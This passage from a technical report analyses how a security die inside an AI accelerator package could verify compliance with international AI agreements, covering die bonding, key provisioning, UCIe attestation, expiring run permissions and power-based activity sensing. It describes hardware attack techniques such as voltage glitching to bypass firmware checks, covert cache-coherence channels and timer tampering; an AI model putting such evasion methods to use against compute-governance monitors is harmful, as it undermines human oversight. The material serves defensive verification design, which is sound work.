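In a follow-up, *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (2013), Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues proposed that a trusted foundry make the control plane, an ordinary commercial foundry make the processor, and a trusted facility join the two dies. They found that 128 general-purpose connection points would add about 4.5% to the area of a very simple processor. The percentage would presumably be much smaller for a modern processor.

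The proposal comes close to a security die for AI agreements, but two of its assumptions do not fit that use. Valamehr and colleagues excluded hardware Trojans from their threat model and doubted that an extra layer could make a processor full of them trustworthy. Nabeel and colleagues later made the same point about the connection points, which a malicious manufacturer could alter to feed the monitor false data. The 2010 design also treated security as an optional extra, so the processor had to work normally without the control plane, and resistors restored every connection when the layer was missing. Under a treaty, an accelerator's compute die would instead have to stay off until the security die enabled it.

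With current technology, TSMC would bond the security die to the compute die and then mount the pair on an interposer. TSMC's 2024 annual report describes one version of SoIC in production that joins the face of one die to the back of another, and a face-to-face version still in qualification. The face-to-face version seals the circuits of both dies between two layers of silicon.

A security die on top would sit between part of the compute die and the cooler. One underneath would leave the compute die's path to the cooler clear, but some of the compute die's power and data might have to pass up through it. Valamehr and colleagues expected stacked chips to run hotter, and to have lower yields because both dies have to work. Failures are especially expensive here because a bad bond can destroy a large compute die made on the newest process. Das Sharma says that UCIe-3D reduces the circuits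 that protect against static electricity, and removes them at pitches of 3 µm and below. Loose dies would then be easier to damage when an inspector handles and tests them.

### Access at the cost of inspection

Closer bonding gives the security die more access and makes it harder to remove. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that buyers in China were already desoldering HBM from GPU packages to reuse it. Two hybrid-bonded dies would be much harder to separate intact, although Valamehr and colleagues note that professional attackers can grind a layer away.

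The same bond hides the security die from inspectors. In a side-by-side package, they could watch the factory place the die and see its back before the lid went on, but they would need imaging methods to check its circuits, which would already face down. With a face-to-face hybrid bond, inspectors would have to examine the die before bonding and then watch it continuously until the two surfaces were joined. After that, they could check it only by looking through solid silicon or destroying the chip.

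Closer bonding also makes the security die's maker more dependent on the accelerator company. For a side-by-side die, the two parties have to agree on a link, a power supply and a space on the interposer. For a hybrid-bonded die, they have to agree on the pitch and position of perhaps 100,000 contacts, and the accelerator company must reveal what many of them do. Each new compute die might need a new security die and another audit. If the foundry that makes the compute die also does the bonding, a state that distrusts that foundry gains little from having the security die made elsewhere.

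The side-by-side position therefore looks the most practical for a first version, since an independent company could supply the same die for several accelerators. Its weak access could be acceptable if the agreement only needed identities and licences, and if the compute die could not run without the security die. To measure AI work without relying on the compute die's own reports, the security die would have to sit on the path to memory. Its designers would then need far more help from the companies they are supposed to be independent of.

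## How would the dies in a package prove their identity and state to one another?

A security die beside the compute die would depend on messages from other dies, so it would need a way to check which die sent each message and whether anyone had changed it on the way. These checks are rarely needed inside a single piece of silicon, where an attacker can't easily swap one block for another or reach the wires between them. Chiplets make both easier. Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025) warn in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* that an attacker can find and probe the links between dies more easily than wiring within a die, and that a counterfeit chiplet could enter through the supply chain. According to the UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a tutorial for chip designers, opening the package exposes these links even though the dies' own circuits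 stay covered.

### Where the keys come from

Every identity check relies on a secret that a genuine die holds and an impostor lacks. The manufacturer can install this secret at the factory by writing a random number into the die's fuses, which are tiny connections that a current changes permanently. The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a genuine die. But a factory that writes the secret can also keep a copy and impersonate the die later. A safer method is for the die to generate its own private key and release only the matching public key.

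A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a die's secret from small manufacturing differences, so the die doesn't have to store it. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and these differences make most cells favour the same value every time. The secret disappears when the power goes off, so an attacker who examines the chip under a microscope has less to find.

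The readings are noisy, however. If each cell has a 5% chance of flipping, a reading of 256 cells will repeat exactly only about twice in a million attempts. The die needs error-correction data, which the factory usually creates when it first tests the die, and this data must not reveal the secret. Someone trustworthy also has to record the die's public key and confirm which die it came from. If a factory secretly altered the design before this step, the PUF would still give the altered die a valid identity.

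A die's identity reveals nothing about its firmware, which the owner may be able to replace. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, addresses this by deriving new keys from the firmware itself. It uses hashes and a keyed hash called HMAC, which only someone with the right key can compute. Permanent start-up code hashes the first layer of firmware and combines the result with the die's secret to make a new secret. It then blocks access to the original until the next restart. Each layer does the same for the layer after it:

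*S*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*S*ₙ, hash of firmware layer *n* + 1)

Changing one byte of a layer changes that layer's secret and the secrets of all later layers, so the altered firmware can't sign messages with the original firmware's key. Each layer also issues a certificate for the next layer's public key, which creates a chain from the manufacturer to the running firmware. The certificate format is still changing, and version 1.2 of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) was in public review in July. DICE shows which firmware is running, but someone still has to decide whether that firmware is trustworthy.

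### From power-on to a report

Devices from different companies already authenticate one another with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a set of standard messages from the industry association DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) covers certificates, challenges, firmware measurements and session keys. If a security die ran these checks, a start-up might go like this:

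1. The security die starts from its own permanent code while the compute die waits. The dies bring up their links, and one of them maps the package. In UCIe, this die gives each chiplet an ID number and works out the routes that management messages will take, as Negi and Dixit, in *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, explain. Two linked chiplets have a window of some milliseconds to come online before the link times out.
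2. The security die asks for the compute die's certificates and sends it a new random number, called a challenge. The compute die signs the challenge with its private key. An old recording would contain the wrong number, so replaying it would fail. SPDM also lets the compute die check the security die in the same way.
3. The compute die receives its firmware. Its root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature, rejects old versions with known flaws and records a hash. The security die then requests this measurement and compares it with a list of approved versions.
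4. The dies agree on temporary session keys, using either their certificates or a secret that the factory installed in both. They never send the keys openly, because someone could be listening on the link. SPDM includes regular "heartbeat" messages to show that the session is still active, and other messages for replacing its keys.
5. The dies close their debug ports. Engineers use these ports to read a chip's memory and control its circuits when looking for faults, so an attacker would find them just as useful. A cautious design would close them earlier, before there were any session keys to steal.
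6. An outside verifier sends its own challenge into the package. The security die signs it together with the dies' identities, firmware measurements and debug status. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, then decides whether it accepts the reported firmware.

The dies would repeat most of this after every reset or loss of power, since someone could have swapped a component in the meantime.

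The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that publishes an open-source root of trust called Caliptra, requires the root of trust to control the configuration it reports on. Otherwise, another component could change the compute die's settings a moment after they were read. The root of trust must also control the die's security states, because some of them deliberately give an outside operator full access for debugging. A separate security die would not automatically have this control over the compute die, so it would have to rely on a root of trust that the accelerator company had put there.

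### What UCIe adds

The first version of UCIe, released in 2022, left most security to the older protocols it carried. *ToSHI*, a paper by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, described it as "silent" on which security policies a package designer should use. The paper also noted that companies assembling packages don't receive the design files for other companies' chiplets, and that no independent body checks the chiplets for them.

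UCIe 2.0, released in August 2024, added a system for managing all the chiplets in a package. Each chiplet that supports it has a management fabric, a small network that connects the circuits responsible for functions such as testing, temperature control and firmware loading. One of these circuits, the management director, finds and configures the others and acts as the root of trust for management. A bridge connects the fabric to the circuit board. But Das Sharma describes all of this as optional, so a chiplet can comply with UCIe 2.0 without it.

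The same fabric carries debug traffic. Engineers can't plug an instrument into the inside of a package, and some chiplets have no direct connection to its pins, so UCIe lets engineers reach those chiplets' test circuits through other chiplets. This makes faults easier to find, but an attacker who controls the director might be able to open debug functions across the package.

The UCIe Consortium has since published an engineering change notice, a formal amendment, to address this problem. The consortium lists it without a date, between UCIe 2.0 and the August 2025 release of UCIe 3.0. The notice defines a Chiplet Trust Agent, a hardened module in each chiplet that manages keys and provides security services. It also defines Chiplet Security State and Control, which reports whether the chiplet is in manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis or end of life, and controls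 access to its test and debug functions. Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State (TRoCS) lets a "Security Director" check that each chiplet is in the expected state during and after start-up.

TRoCS uses keys shared by the director and chiplet rather than public-key signatures. A keyed hash takes far less circuitry than a signature, so this choice fits the consortium's earlier design rules, which called for very small management circuits and ruled out complex protocols that would need a processor in every chiplet.

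*Driving the Future of Automotive Compute with UCIe* (Chavali and Sousa, 2026) explains that the longer management link in UCIe 3.0 made it easier to connect the director directly to every chiplet. With direct connections, no chiplet in between can alter or delay the messages. UCIe 3.0 also added standard signals for slowing or shutting down an overheating package.

UCIe 4.0, which the consortium announced on 12 November 2026, includes TRoCS and adds management channels with integrity protection in both directions, so the director and a chiplet can each detect if someone has changed a message from the other. Integrity protection does not hide what the messages contain. The announcement, in TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*, describes link-health monitoring and a power-saving mode as optional, but does not specify whether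 every chiplet must have TRoCS or the protected channels. A treaty would have to require these features by name, since compliance with UCIe alone might not guarantee them.

### One TRoCS-style check

Suppose a director and a chiplet share a 256-bit key, *K*. The director expects the chiplet to be in field operation, with its debug port closed and version 7 of its firmware running. Call this expected state *E*, and the state that the chiplet's trust agent detects *D*. In a simplified version of the exchange, the director sends a random 128-bit challenge, *c*, and the chiplet replies with

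*r* = HMAC(*K*, *c* followed by *D*).

The director computes HMAC(*K*, *c* followed by *E*) itself. If the two results match, *D* and *E* must be the same. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

| Situation | Does the reply match? |
|---|---|
| Genuine chiplet in the expected state | Yes |
| Trust agent detects an open debug port | No |
| Counterfeit chiplet without the key | No, barring a guess with odds of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ |
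| Attacker replays an old reply | No |
| Attacker forwards the challenge to a genuine chiplet elsewhere | Yes |
| Hidden circuit gives the trust agent a false state | Yes |
| Chiplet changes state just after replying | Yes |

The challenge and a 256-bit reply together take about half a microsecond to cross UCIe's simplest management link, not counting packet headers or the time to compute the hash. The director could repeat the check a thousand times per second using less than 0.1% of the link's capacity, leaving little time for a change of state to go undetected.

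Timing also helps against forwarding. A relay over a data-centre network would add microseconds of delay, which a director with a direct connection could detect. A relay device on the same circuit board might add only a few nanoseconds, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

A matching reply therefore shows that something with access to *K* received this challenge and used the expected state to answer it. It does not show that the chiplet was designed honestly or what the accelerator is computing. An authentic compute die could pass every check and still send false reports about its work.

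The shared key creates another problem for a treaty because the director also holds *K* and can produce a valid reply without contacting the chiplet. This is harmless when the director is only checking the chiplet for its own use, but a foreign government can't treat a record of the exchange as evidence unless it trusts the director. The report that leaves the package therefore needs a signature from a private key that only the security die holds.

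### Who would be in charge of the package?

Commercial chiplet security assumes that one company has final authority. In Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, Rambus, which sells root-of-trust designs, argues that a package needs one component to define and enforce trust, because separate policies for each chiplet would be inconsistent and hard to operate. A later article in the same series has that component decide which vendors, versions and lifecycle states to accept. In the UCIe Consortium's 2023 tutorial, the package's main die, called the anchor die, similarly loads security policies that smaller roots of trust on the other chiplets must enforce.

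If the security die were one of those other chiplets, the accelerator company's anchor die would control the device that is supposed to check it. The anchor die might be able to load new policies into the security die, or put it into failure analysis and open its debug functions. A treaty could instead make the security die the director. Then a foreign-approved component would control the whole accelerator's firmware and debug access, and the accelerator company and the chip's owner would have good reasons to object.

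UCIe might allow a compromise, because its management system can have separate domains, each with its own director, connected by a bridge. The accelerator company's director could keep control of ordinary functions such as power and temperature, while the security die ran its own domain. The security die would accept requests for reports across the bridge but refuse commands to change its firmware, policies or debug settings. The compute die would still have to answer the security die's challenges and, if the agreement required licences, wait for permission to run. This arrangement seems the most promising of the three, though it would need careful design to keep the two directors from giving the compute die conflicting instructions.

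### Keys that neither state controls

Rival states would also have to agree on who installs the keys. A state that installed them alone could copy them and forge reports. The states may not trust the manufacturer to install them either.

For a shared key like the one in TRoCS, each state could supply a random 256-bit number, and the dies could combine the two by adding each pair of bits and discarding the carry. A state that knows only its own number learns nothing about the key. But both the security die and the compute die must hold the key, and neither state can fully inspect the compute die. If its designer had added a way to leak the key, anyone who obtained it could impersonate the compute die. Shared keys are therefore best for routine checks inside the package.

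The security die's signing key is easier to protect because it never has to leave the die. The die could generate the key itself, and both states could sign the certificate for its public key. A verifier would reject any die without both signatures, so neither state could secretly register fake dies. Either state could also block new dies by refusing to sign, so the agreement would need a way to settle such disputes.

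The remaining worry is a rigged random-number generator that produces keys its designer can predict. The most common modern signature keys allow a partial defence, because if a die adds several private keys together, anyone can calculate the public key of the total from the separate public keys. The die would first publish a public key of its own. Each state would then send the die a secret number and publish the matching public key. The die would add both numbers to its private key, and everyone could check that its final public key was the correct combination. To predict the final private key, an attacker would need both states' secret numbers as well as the die's original key. The die would have to publish its key first because a rigged die that already had the states' numbers could use a starting key that cancelled them out. A rigged die could also leak its private key later through subtle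 patterns in its signatures, so the states would still have to audit the design.

The states may trust different signature methods. SPDM supports SM2, a Chinese national standard for signatures, alongside methods common in the United States and Europe. A security die could sign each report twice, using each state's preferred method with a separate key. A forger would then have to break both methods or steal both keys.

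These steps might not slow production much. If they took one second per die, a single machine could process five million dies in about 58 days, and factories could run several machines at once. Guarding the machines would probably be harder. Each state would want to inspect the equipment that handles its secret numbers, and inspectors would have to watch the factory record which security die belonged with which compute die.

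The same joint control would have to continue after the chip left the factory. UCIe's failure-analysis state lets engineers investigate faulty chiplets. If the manufacturer alone could put a security die into that state, it could use a supposed repair to open the debug ports and take the keys. To prevent this, the die could require approval from both countries or permanently erase its keys before opening the ports. Erasure is simpler and safer, but the repaired package would need new keys before returning to use.

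### Do leading accelerators use UCIe?

Most of the biggest accelerators have relied on proprietary links. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the predecessor of Rubin, connects its two compute dies with Nvidia's own NV-HBI, and AMD's MI300 series uses Infinity Fabric, which is also proprietary. It is unclear whether either company has adopted UCIe anywhere in its newest AI accelerators.

AMD has announced UCIe support for another product line, its Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable circuits. They support version 1.1, which predates the management fabric. A leading accelerator could therefore include UCIe and still have none of the functions the security die needs.

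An accelerator company could keep its proprietary main link for AI data and add UCIe's small management link for the security die. It would also have to change the compute die's design to include a trust agent connected to the circuits that hold the die's firmware measurements and debug settings.

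## What could a security die observe and control?

Once the security die has identified the other dies and checked their firmware, it can begin to verify how the owner uses the accelerator. Some connections would mainly let it stop the accelerator, while others would mainly let it observe the work. For example, a single wire is enough to hold a processor in reset, but it carries no information about the work. The die could observe more from the traffic between the compute die and its memory, which includes most of the data in an AI workload, but the data rates would be hard for a small die to handle.

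### Starting, slowing and stopping

Every processor has a reset signal that holds its circuits in a fixed starting state. If the security die controlled this signal, the accelerator could not start until the die released the reset. The die would not need to be fast, because an extra second at start-up would hardly affect the owner. But it could detect only that someone wanted to start the accelerator. It would also need to be able to reapply the reset later, since a training run can last for weeks.

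UCIe 3.0 offers a related form of control. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) describes a start-up method in which the director chiplet loads firmware from outside the package and passes it to the other chiplets, which wait for it. The other chiplets don't need their own flash memory, where devices normally store firmware. If the security die were the director and the compute die had no other source of firmware, removing the security die would leave the compute die with only its permanent start-up code. Sending a 50-megabyte firmware file over the management link would take about half a second.

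Approving firmware would let the security die identify exactly which version the compute die had received and reject versions that disabled a security feature. This would reveal little about the compute die's workload, since the same firmware can run both permitted and forbidden training jobs. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker can sometimes load unapproved firmware by disturbing the chip's supply voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check may wrongly pass.

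The security die could also control the compute die's clock, which sets the pace of its circuits, or the switches that supply its power. Either would let it stop work already under way. Cutting the power erases the accelerator's memory, so the owner would lose any work done since the last save. Slowing the clock first would be gentler, because it would give the owner time to save the work or settle a dispute. The security die could also use power readings to estimate roughly how busy the accelerator was.

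UCIe 3.0 includes two signals that could do some of this, although they are meant to prevent overheating. Each has a dedicated wire that joins all the participating chiplets, and any chiplet can activate the signal by pulling the wire's voltage down. The fast throttle signal makes the chiplets slow to a level agreed in advance. The emergency shutdown signal goes to the power supplies inside and outside the package. Rea and Choudhary also describe priority messages for events that need a response within 1 to 10 microseconds. These messages interrupt ordinary traffic on the management link and take no more than 60 nanoseconds to send.

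The throttle and shutdown signals would be an unreliable way for the security die to restrict the accelerator. They are inactive by default, so if an attacker cut the security die's wire, the accelerator would keep running. A change in voltage also doesn't identify its sender, so a faulty or malicious chiplet could shut down the whole package. A treaty would instead need the accelerator to run only while the security die keeps sending an authenticated "continue" signal. The shutdown wire could remain as a backup.

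### A permission that expires

An agreement could use these controls to enforce a run permission, which would let one accelerator work for a limited time. A simple version might go like this:

1. Before its current permission expires, the security die generates a random number. It signs a request that contains this number and its own identity.
2. The parties to the agreement decide whether to renew. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on auditors receiving evidence that the accelerator has followed the rules.
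3. The required number of parties sign a new permission. It contains the die's identity, the random number and an expiry time, such as seven days later.
4. The security die checks the signatures, identity and random number, then resets its timer. It deletes the random number so that nobody can use the permission twice.
5. If the timer is about to run out and no new permission has arrived, the security die slows the accelerator. When the time is up, it holds the accelerator in reset.

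A permission copied to another accelerator would not work because that accelerator's security die has a different identity. Sending permissions would create very little traffic. A 10-kilobyte permission would cross the management link in a tenth of a millisecond, and if ten million accelerators renewed every week, the parties would need to sign only about 17 permissions per second.

The timer would be an obvious target for tampering. If it relied on a clock signal from the circuit board, the owner could slow that signal and make a seven-day permission last seventy days. The security die could instead count the compute die's clock cycles, so that slowing the clock would also slow the work. But then permissions would not expire while accelerators were in storage, and a state could stockpile accelerators with unused permissions before breaking the agreement. Limiting both elapsed time and clock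 cycles would be safer. The security die would also have to treat a loss of power as the end of the permission, unless it had a battery to keep its timer running.

Run permissions would give the signing parties great power over the owner. Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 that accelerators could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size, so an owner who lost a dispute could keep using them for smaller jobs. They also thought the hardware could work offline. The owner could carry requests and permissions in and out on a storage device and inspect them on the way, which should make it harder to hide spying in the renewal process.

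### Debug ports and command queues

The security die could keep the compute die's debug ports closed, or at least report when someone opened them. Either would require very little bandwidth. The die could also use the ports to inspect the compute die's internal state, but the management link is far too slow to keep up with AI work. Copying all 432 gigabytes of memory in an MI455X would take 72 minutes at 800 megabits per second, and the contents would change in the meantime. The accelerator company would probably also object to giving a foreign-approved component such deep access.

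A command queue would reveal more about the work itself. The server's main processor gives an accelerator work by placing commands in a queue. A typical command specifies a small program, called a kernel, and the location of its data. A security die that received these commands could record which kernels ran, in what order and on how much data. It could also block any kernel not on an approved list.

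Checking these commands would be manageable for a small die. If the accelerator received 100,000 commands per second at 500 bytes each, they would use half the capacity of the management link. Checking each one might take a microsecond or more, but the die could check waiting commands while the accelerator worked on earlier ones. A processor based on an existing open-source root of trust might be enough. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending Caliptra or a similar design, OpenTitan.

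But the queue may be misleading. A kernel can run for a long time and read further instructions from memory, so the queue might show one harmless command while the accelerator does many different things. Petrie and Aarne say that monitoring kernels is useful if the verifier trusts the accelerator to execute its instructions. That assumption would often be reasonable for a cloud company checking its customers, but it is a large one when the verifier distrusts the accelerator's designer.

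### The interlock

The FlexHEG proposals reduce this dependence with an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path that lets the guarantee processor read or block everything entering or leaving the accelerator. The guarantee processor must be able to interpret this traffic, but it can treat the accelerator itself as a black box, so the accelerator company does not have to reveal much about its circuits.

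External traffic is informative because the accelerators in a large training run have to exchange data constantly. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator alone might appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. But the pattern of traffic between them can show how they have divided the work and how many are taking part.

An interlock could also control which accelerators can work together. Before a job, the owner would declare which ones would exchange data. Each guarantee processor would then get the public keys of its approved partners, either from an outside authority or from a local table. It would create a session key for its outgoing data, encrypt a copy of the key for each partner, and send the copies. An accelerator outside the group might receive the data but could not decrypt it. The outside authority could also limit how long the group worked together or how much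 data its members exchanged.

Petrie and Aarne use one key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. As a result, anyone who compromises one accelerator gets the keys of all the accelerators that send data to it, and can read their messages or forge new ones. If each sender occasionally signed its messages with its private key, forgeries would be easier to detect. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them. They would have to decrypt the data first, so each of these switches would need its own guarantee processor.

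The encryption adds little delay. Petrie and Aarne chose AES-GCM, which lets the sender use its key to generate a random-looking stream of bits before the data arrives. Combining the data with this stream then encrypts it in a single, very fast operation. A short authentication code that lets the receiver detect changes can follow separately.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem. An MI455X's external links have a combined peak of about 4.5 TB/s, and an interlock has to keep up with them or slow the accelerator down. It might also need a redesign each time a new accelerator generation has faster links. Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier version in which other circuits handle the encryption and the guarantee processor only reads the data from a buffer. But that version's security depends on who makes the other circuits.

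### How much harder is the path to memory?

A security die between the compute die and its memory could receive far more information than an interlock on the external links, but it would also have to handle far more data, as the MI455X illustrates.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data takes roughly 50 operations per byte, or 75 with authentication. A dedicated encryption circuit, or engine, that processed one 16-byte block per cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock could encrypt 16 gigabytes per second. The number of engines needed would then be the peak traffic, in gigabytes per second, divided by 16.

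Sending the data through another die also uses more power, because the data crosses two links instead of one. Rea and Choudhary give a target of 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for UCIe's fastest links in advanced packages.

| Connection on the MI455X | Peak traffic | Operations per second | Encryption engines | Power for the extra link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 0.6 TB/s | 45 trillion | 38 | 2 W |
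| Other accelerators | 3.6 TB/s | 270 trillion | 225 | 14 W |
| Memory | 23.3 TB/s | 1,750 trillion | 1,460 | 93 W |

Encrypting the memory traffic would therefore take about 39 times as much hardware as encrypting the network traffic. The extra link would use 93 watts, not counting the power used by the security die itself. For comparison, Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

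REACH, a memory controller that corrects errors in HBM data, gives a similar impression of the chip area and power that checking memory traffic would require. According to Semiconductor Engineering, it would occupy 15.2 square millimetres and use 17.5 watts at 3.56 TB/s. Scaled up to the MI455X's memory traffic, it would need about 100 square millimetres and 115 watts. Error correction and security checks are different tasks, but both involve processing every byte at full speed.

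Sampling would reduce the work. Petrie and Aarne propose random authenticity checks for an interlock that can't encrypt everything, and the same idea could apply to memory. If the security die checked a secret 1% of the 16-byte blocks, it would need about 15 engines instead of 1,460. If an attacker altered 459 blocks, or about 7 kilobytes, the die would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Sampling would not keep the data secret, because an eavesdropper could still read the unencrypted blocks.

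The security die could also receive a copy of the memory traffic while the original went directly to its destination, which would avoid delaying the accelerator. The die could not block an individual transfer, but if it found a violation, it could stop the accelerator through the reset or power controls. Most violations of an AI agreement would take hours or weeks, so stopping the accelerator a few seconds late would rarely matter. Holding every transfer until the die has checked it seems justified only if a single transfer could do serious harm, such as leaking a secret key.

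### Guaranteeable Memory

Petrie's Guaranteeable Memory proposal uses the memory path mainly to observe. The chiplet under the HBM stack could produce evidence from memory snapshots, the GPU's instructions, or random checks on the work the owner claims to have done.

A snapshot would record the memory's contents at one moment. The chiplet could hash the data and keep only the hash, while the owner stored the full copy for a possible audit. An MI455X could read its entire memory in about 19 milliseconds at full speed, but the chiplets could work much more slowly if they paused the accelerator. A chiplet that hashed 10 gigabytes per second would need 3.6 seconds for its 36-gigabyte stack. Doing this once an hour would take up 0.1% of the accelerator's time. All the accelerators in a training run would have to pause together, since each depends on results from the others.

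The GPU's instructions are in memory too, so the chiplet could record the programs that the compute die fetched. But processors keep recently used instructions in caches, small, fast memories close to the circuits that need them. The chiplet might therefore record only one fetch whether a program ran ten times or ten million times.

The chiplet's most ambitious use would be to recompute random samples of the accelerator's work. Suppose the owner claims that the accelerator multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. The result has about 67 million entries. To check one entry, the chiplet would need one row from the first matrix and one column from the second. Checking 1,000 random entries would repeat 0.0015% of the work. If 1% of the entries were false, the chiplet would have more than a 99.99% chance of finding at least one.

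Petrie and Aarne ideally want a guarantee processor that could repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. This would require about 0.5% of the accelerator's computing power, which is a lot for a small security die but realistic for a larger one. The checks would also have to allow for the small rounding differences that are common in AI calculations.

Correct results would show that the accelerator did the declared work, but it might also have done other work. The chiplet could look for undeclared work by comparing total memory traffic with what the declared work should produce. Large AI models don't fit in an accelerator's caches, so extra training would normally cause a lot of extra traffic. The chiplet would miss calculations small enough to stay inside the compute die.

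Dividing the observations among chiplets would also make calculations harder to check. Accelerators usually spread neighbouring pieces of data across all their memory stacks to read them in parallel. With one chiplet under each of the MI455X's twelve stacks, each chiplet would see only about a twelfth of a matrix. Each could make its own snapshot, but to check a calculation, the chiplets would have to exchange data through connections that someone else might control.

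UCIe 4.0's link to memory logic dies could make it easier to put security circuits on this path. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary et al., 2025) had proposed connecting existing HBM to the processor through a separate logic die. If a security die included that logic, the data would not have to pass through an additional die. According to the UCIe Consortium, the UCIe 4.0 link carries about 2.5 TB/s per millimetre of die edge, so one millimetre would be enough for a current HBM4 stack.

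### Monitors in an active interposer

The most detailed designs for blocking forbidden memory access use active interposers. A 2020 design by Nabeel and colleagues has 64 small Arm cores across four chiplets and memory in four more. They assumed that any of these chiplets might contain a Trojan. Only the interposer and the final assembly had to be trustworthy.

The interposer has a transaction monitor in front of each memory chiplet. The monitor's rules specify which address ranges each core may read or write, and the monitor blocks any request that no rule allows. A malicious core can't impersonate another core, because the interposer adds the sending core's ID number to each request. In one simulation, the cores divided up a common signal-processing calculation. When one core tried to overwrite another's result, the monitor blocked the request and returned an error.

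The monitors can also prevent a core from writing particular data, such as a secret key, to shared memory. This adds one clock cycle to the writes it covers, while the address checks add no delay. The secure version used 13% more power than the same system without monitors, but did not need a larger interposer. However, each monitor had only 16 rules of each type, and doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the monitors' overheads.

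These monitors miss attacks that don't involve forbidden memory access. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses the messages that keep processor caches consistent. Before a core changes data, other cores must discard their copies, so the system may broadcast the data's address to every chiplet. A spy program can encode a secret in the addresses it requests permission to change, and a Trojan in another chiplet can decode it from the broadcasts at up to 4.22 megabits per second. The transaction monitor would not block these requests because each one is legal.

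The solution was to add coherence message checkers. One type checks messages as they leave a chiplet and enter the interposer. Another sits next to the memory controllers and keeps broadcasts from reaching chiplets that aren't authorized to access the data. In simulations of a 64-core system based on RISC-V, an open processor design, the checkers slowed programs by about 4% on average. Williams and colleagues explain that programs that often needed data from outside their caches slowed down more. Some combinations of programs ran faster with the checkers, because blocking unnecessary broadcasts reduced traffic.

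The 4% figure is for a general-purpose processor and may not apply to an AI accelerator. The 2020 design ran at about 100 megahertz and moved 4 bytes at a time, so each monitor handled at most 0.4 gigabytes per second. The MI455X's memory traffic is almost 60,000 times that rate. Checking addresses would be easier than checking data, because each request has only one address. But even if every request moved 64 bytes, the interposer would have to check 364 billion addresses per second, which would take 364 checkers running in parallel at 1 gigahertz.

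The monitors are also designed to protect chiplets from one another, not to verify a treaty, and a rule about addresses can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Nabeel and colleagues assumed a trusted environment and excluded physical attacks by the system's user. Under a treaty, that user could be a government with physical control of the accelerator and a strong motive to attack it. The monitors could still help protect the security die's own data from the compute die, but the interposer would need much stronger physical protection, and verification would need a separate method for judging whether the AI work is permitted.

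## Could a security die estimate computing from power and activity?

A security die could learn something about the compute die's work without receiving any of its data. Every operation takes energy, so a busy compute die draws more current, gets hotter and emits stronger electromagnetic fields than an idle one. Petrie and Aarne value power measurements because an owner would struggle to falsify them without physically modifying the hardware. Such measurements would be especially useful to a die at the edge of the package, which would otherwise depend on reports from other dies, such as the compute die's own performance counters.

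### What a neighbouring die could sense

When the compute die suddenly draws more current, its supply voltage dips. This is voltage droop, and its size is roughly

droop = *R* × change in current + *L* × rate of change of current

For the security die, *R* and *L* are the resistance and inductance of the part of the supply path that the two dies share. An accelerator that uses 1,000 watts at about 1 volt draws about 1,000 amps. If the shared path had a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, a 10% rise or fall in that current would change the security die's supply voltage by 1 millivolt.

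Ordinary logic gates can detect such small changes. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, which are gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The loop can never settle, so it oscillates, and it slows down when the voltage drops. A counter records the number of oscillations in a fixed time. At 1 gigahertz, there are about 1,000 oscillations in a microsecond, so the counter can detect a change of about 0.1%, or very roughly 1 millivolt. Counting for ten microseconds would make each reading ten times as precise, but the sensor would take only 100,000 readings per second instead of a million.

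A time-to-digital converter is faster. It sends a pulse down a long chain of gates and records how far the pulse gets in one clock cycle. With a 200-megahertz clock, it can take 200 million readings per second. Temperature affects both circuits, and both need a clock that the owner can't manipulate.

Temperature also indicates activity, but heat spreads too slowly to show individual steps of a calculation. A small coil in the security die's wiring could pick up magnetic fields from nearby currents, including a component at the compute die's clock frequency.

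The strength of these signals depends on the security die's position. A security die bonded to the compute die could share almost all of its supply path and use several sensors to compare different parts of it. A security die in the corner of the package might have its own voltage regulator and share only the circuit board's supply. Capacitors along that path would smooth out the fastest changes, and activity from other components would mix with the signal. A security die under a memory stack would be better placed to sense memory activity than arithmetic.

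Voltage regulators also correct slow voltage changes, so a droop sensor would detect changes in activity much better than it would measure total power. To measure energy, the security die would need a current sensor on the compute die's supply.

Some evidence suggests that these signals travel well beyond the chip that produces them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Arefin and Serwadda inferred a GPU's activity from power measurements at a computer's USB and HDMI ports. A die in the same package should receive a clearer signal, but this needs to be tested on a real accelerator.

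The FlexHEG prototype takes a simpler approach, using a separate component to measure the accelerator's power use from outside at high resolution. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such measurements could be used to identify types of work and check other data, but they give no results from the prototype.

### Recognising training

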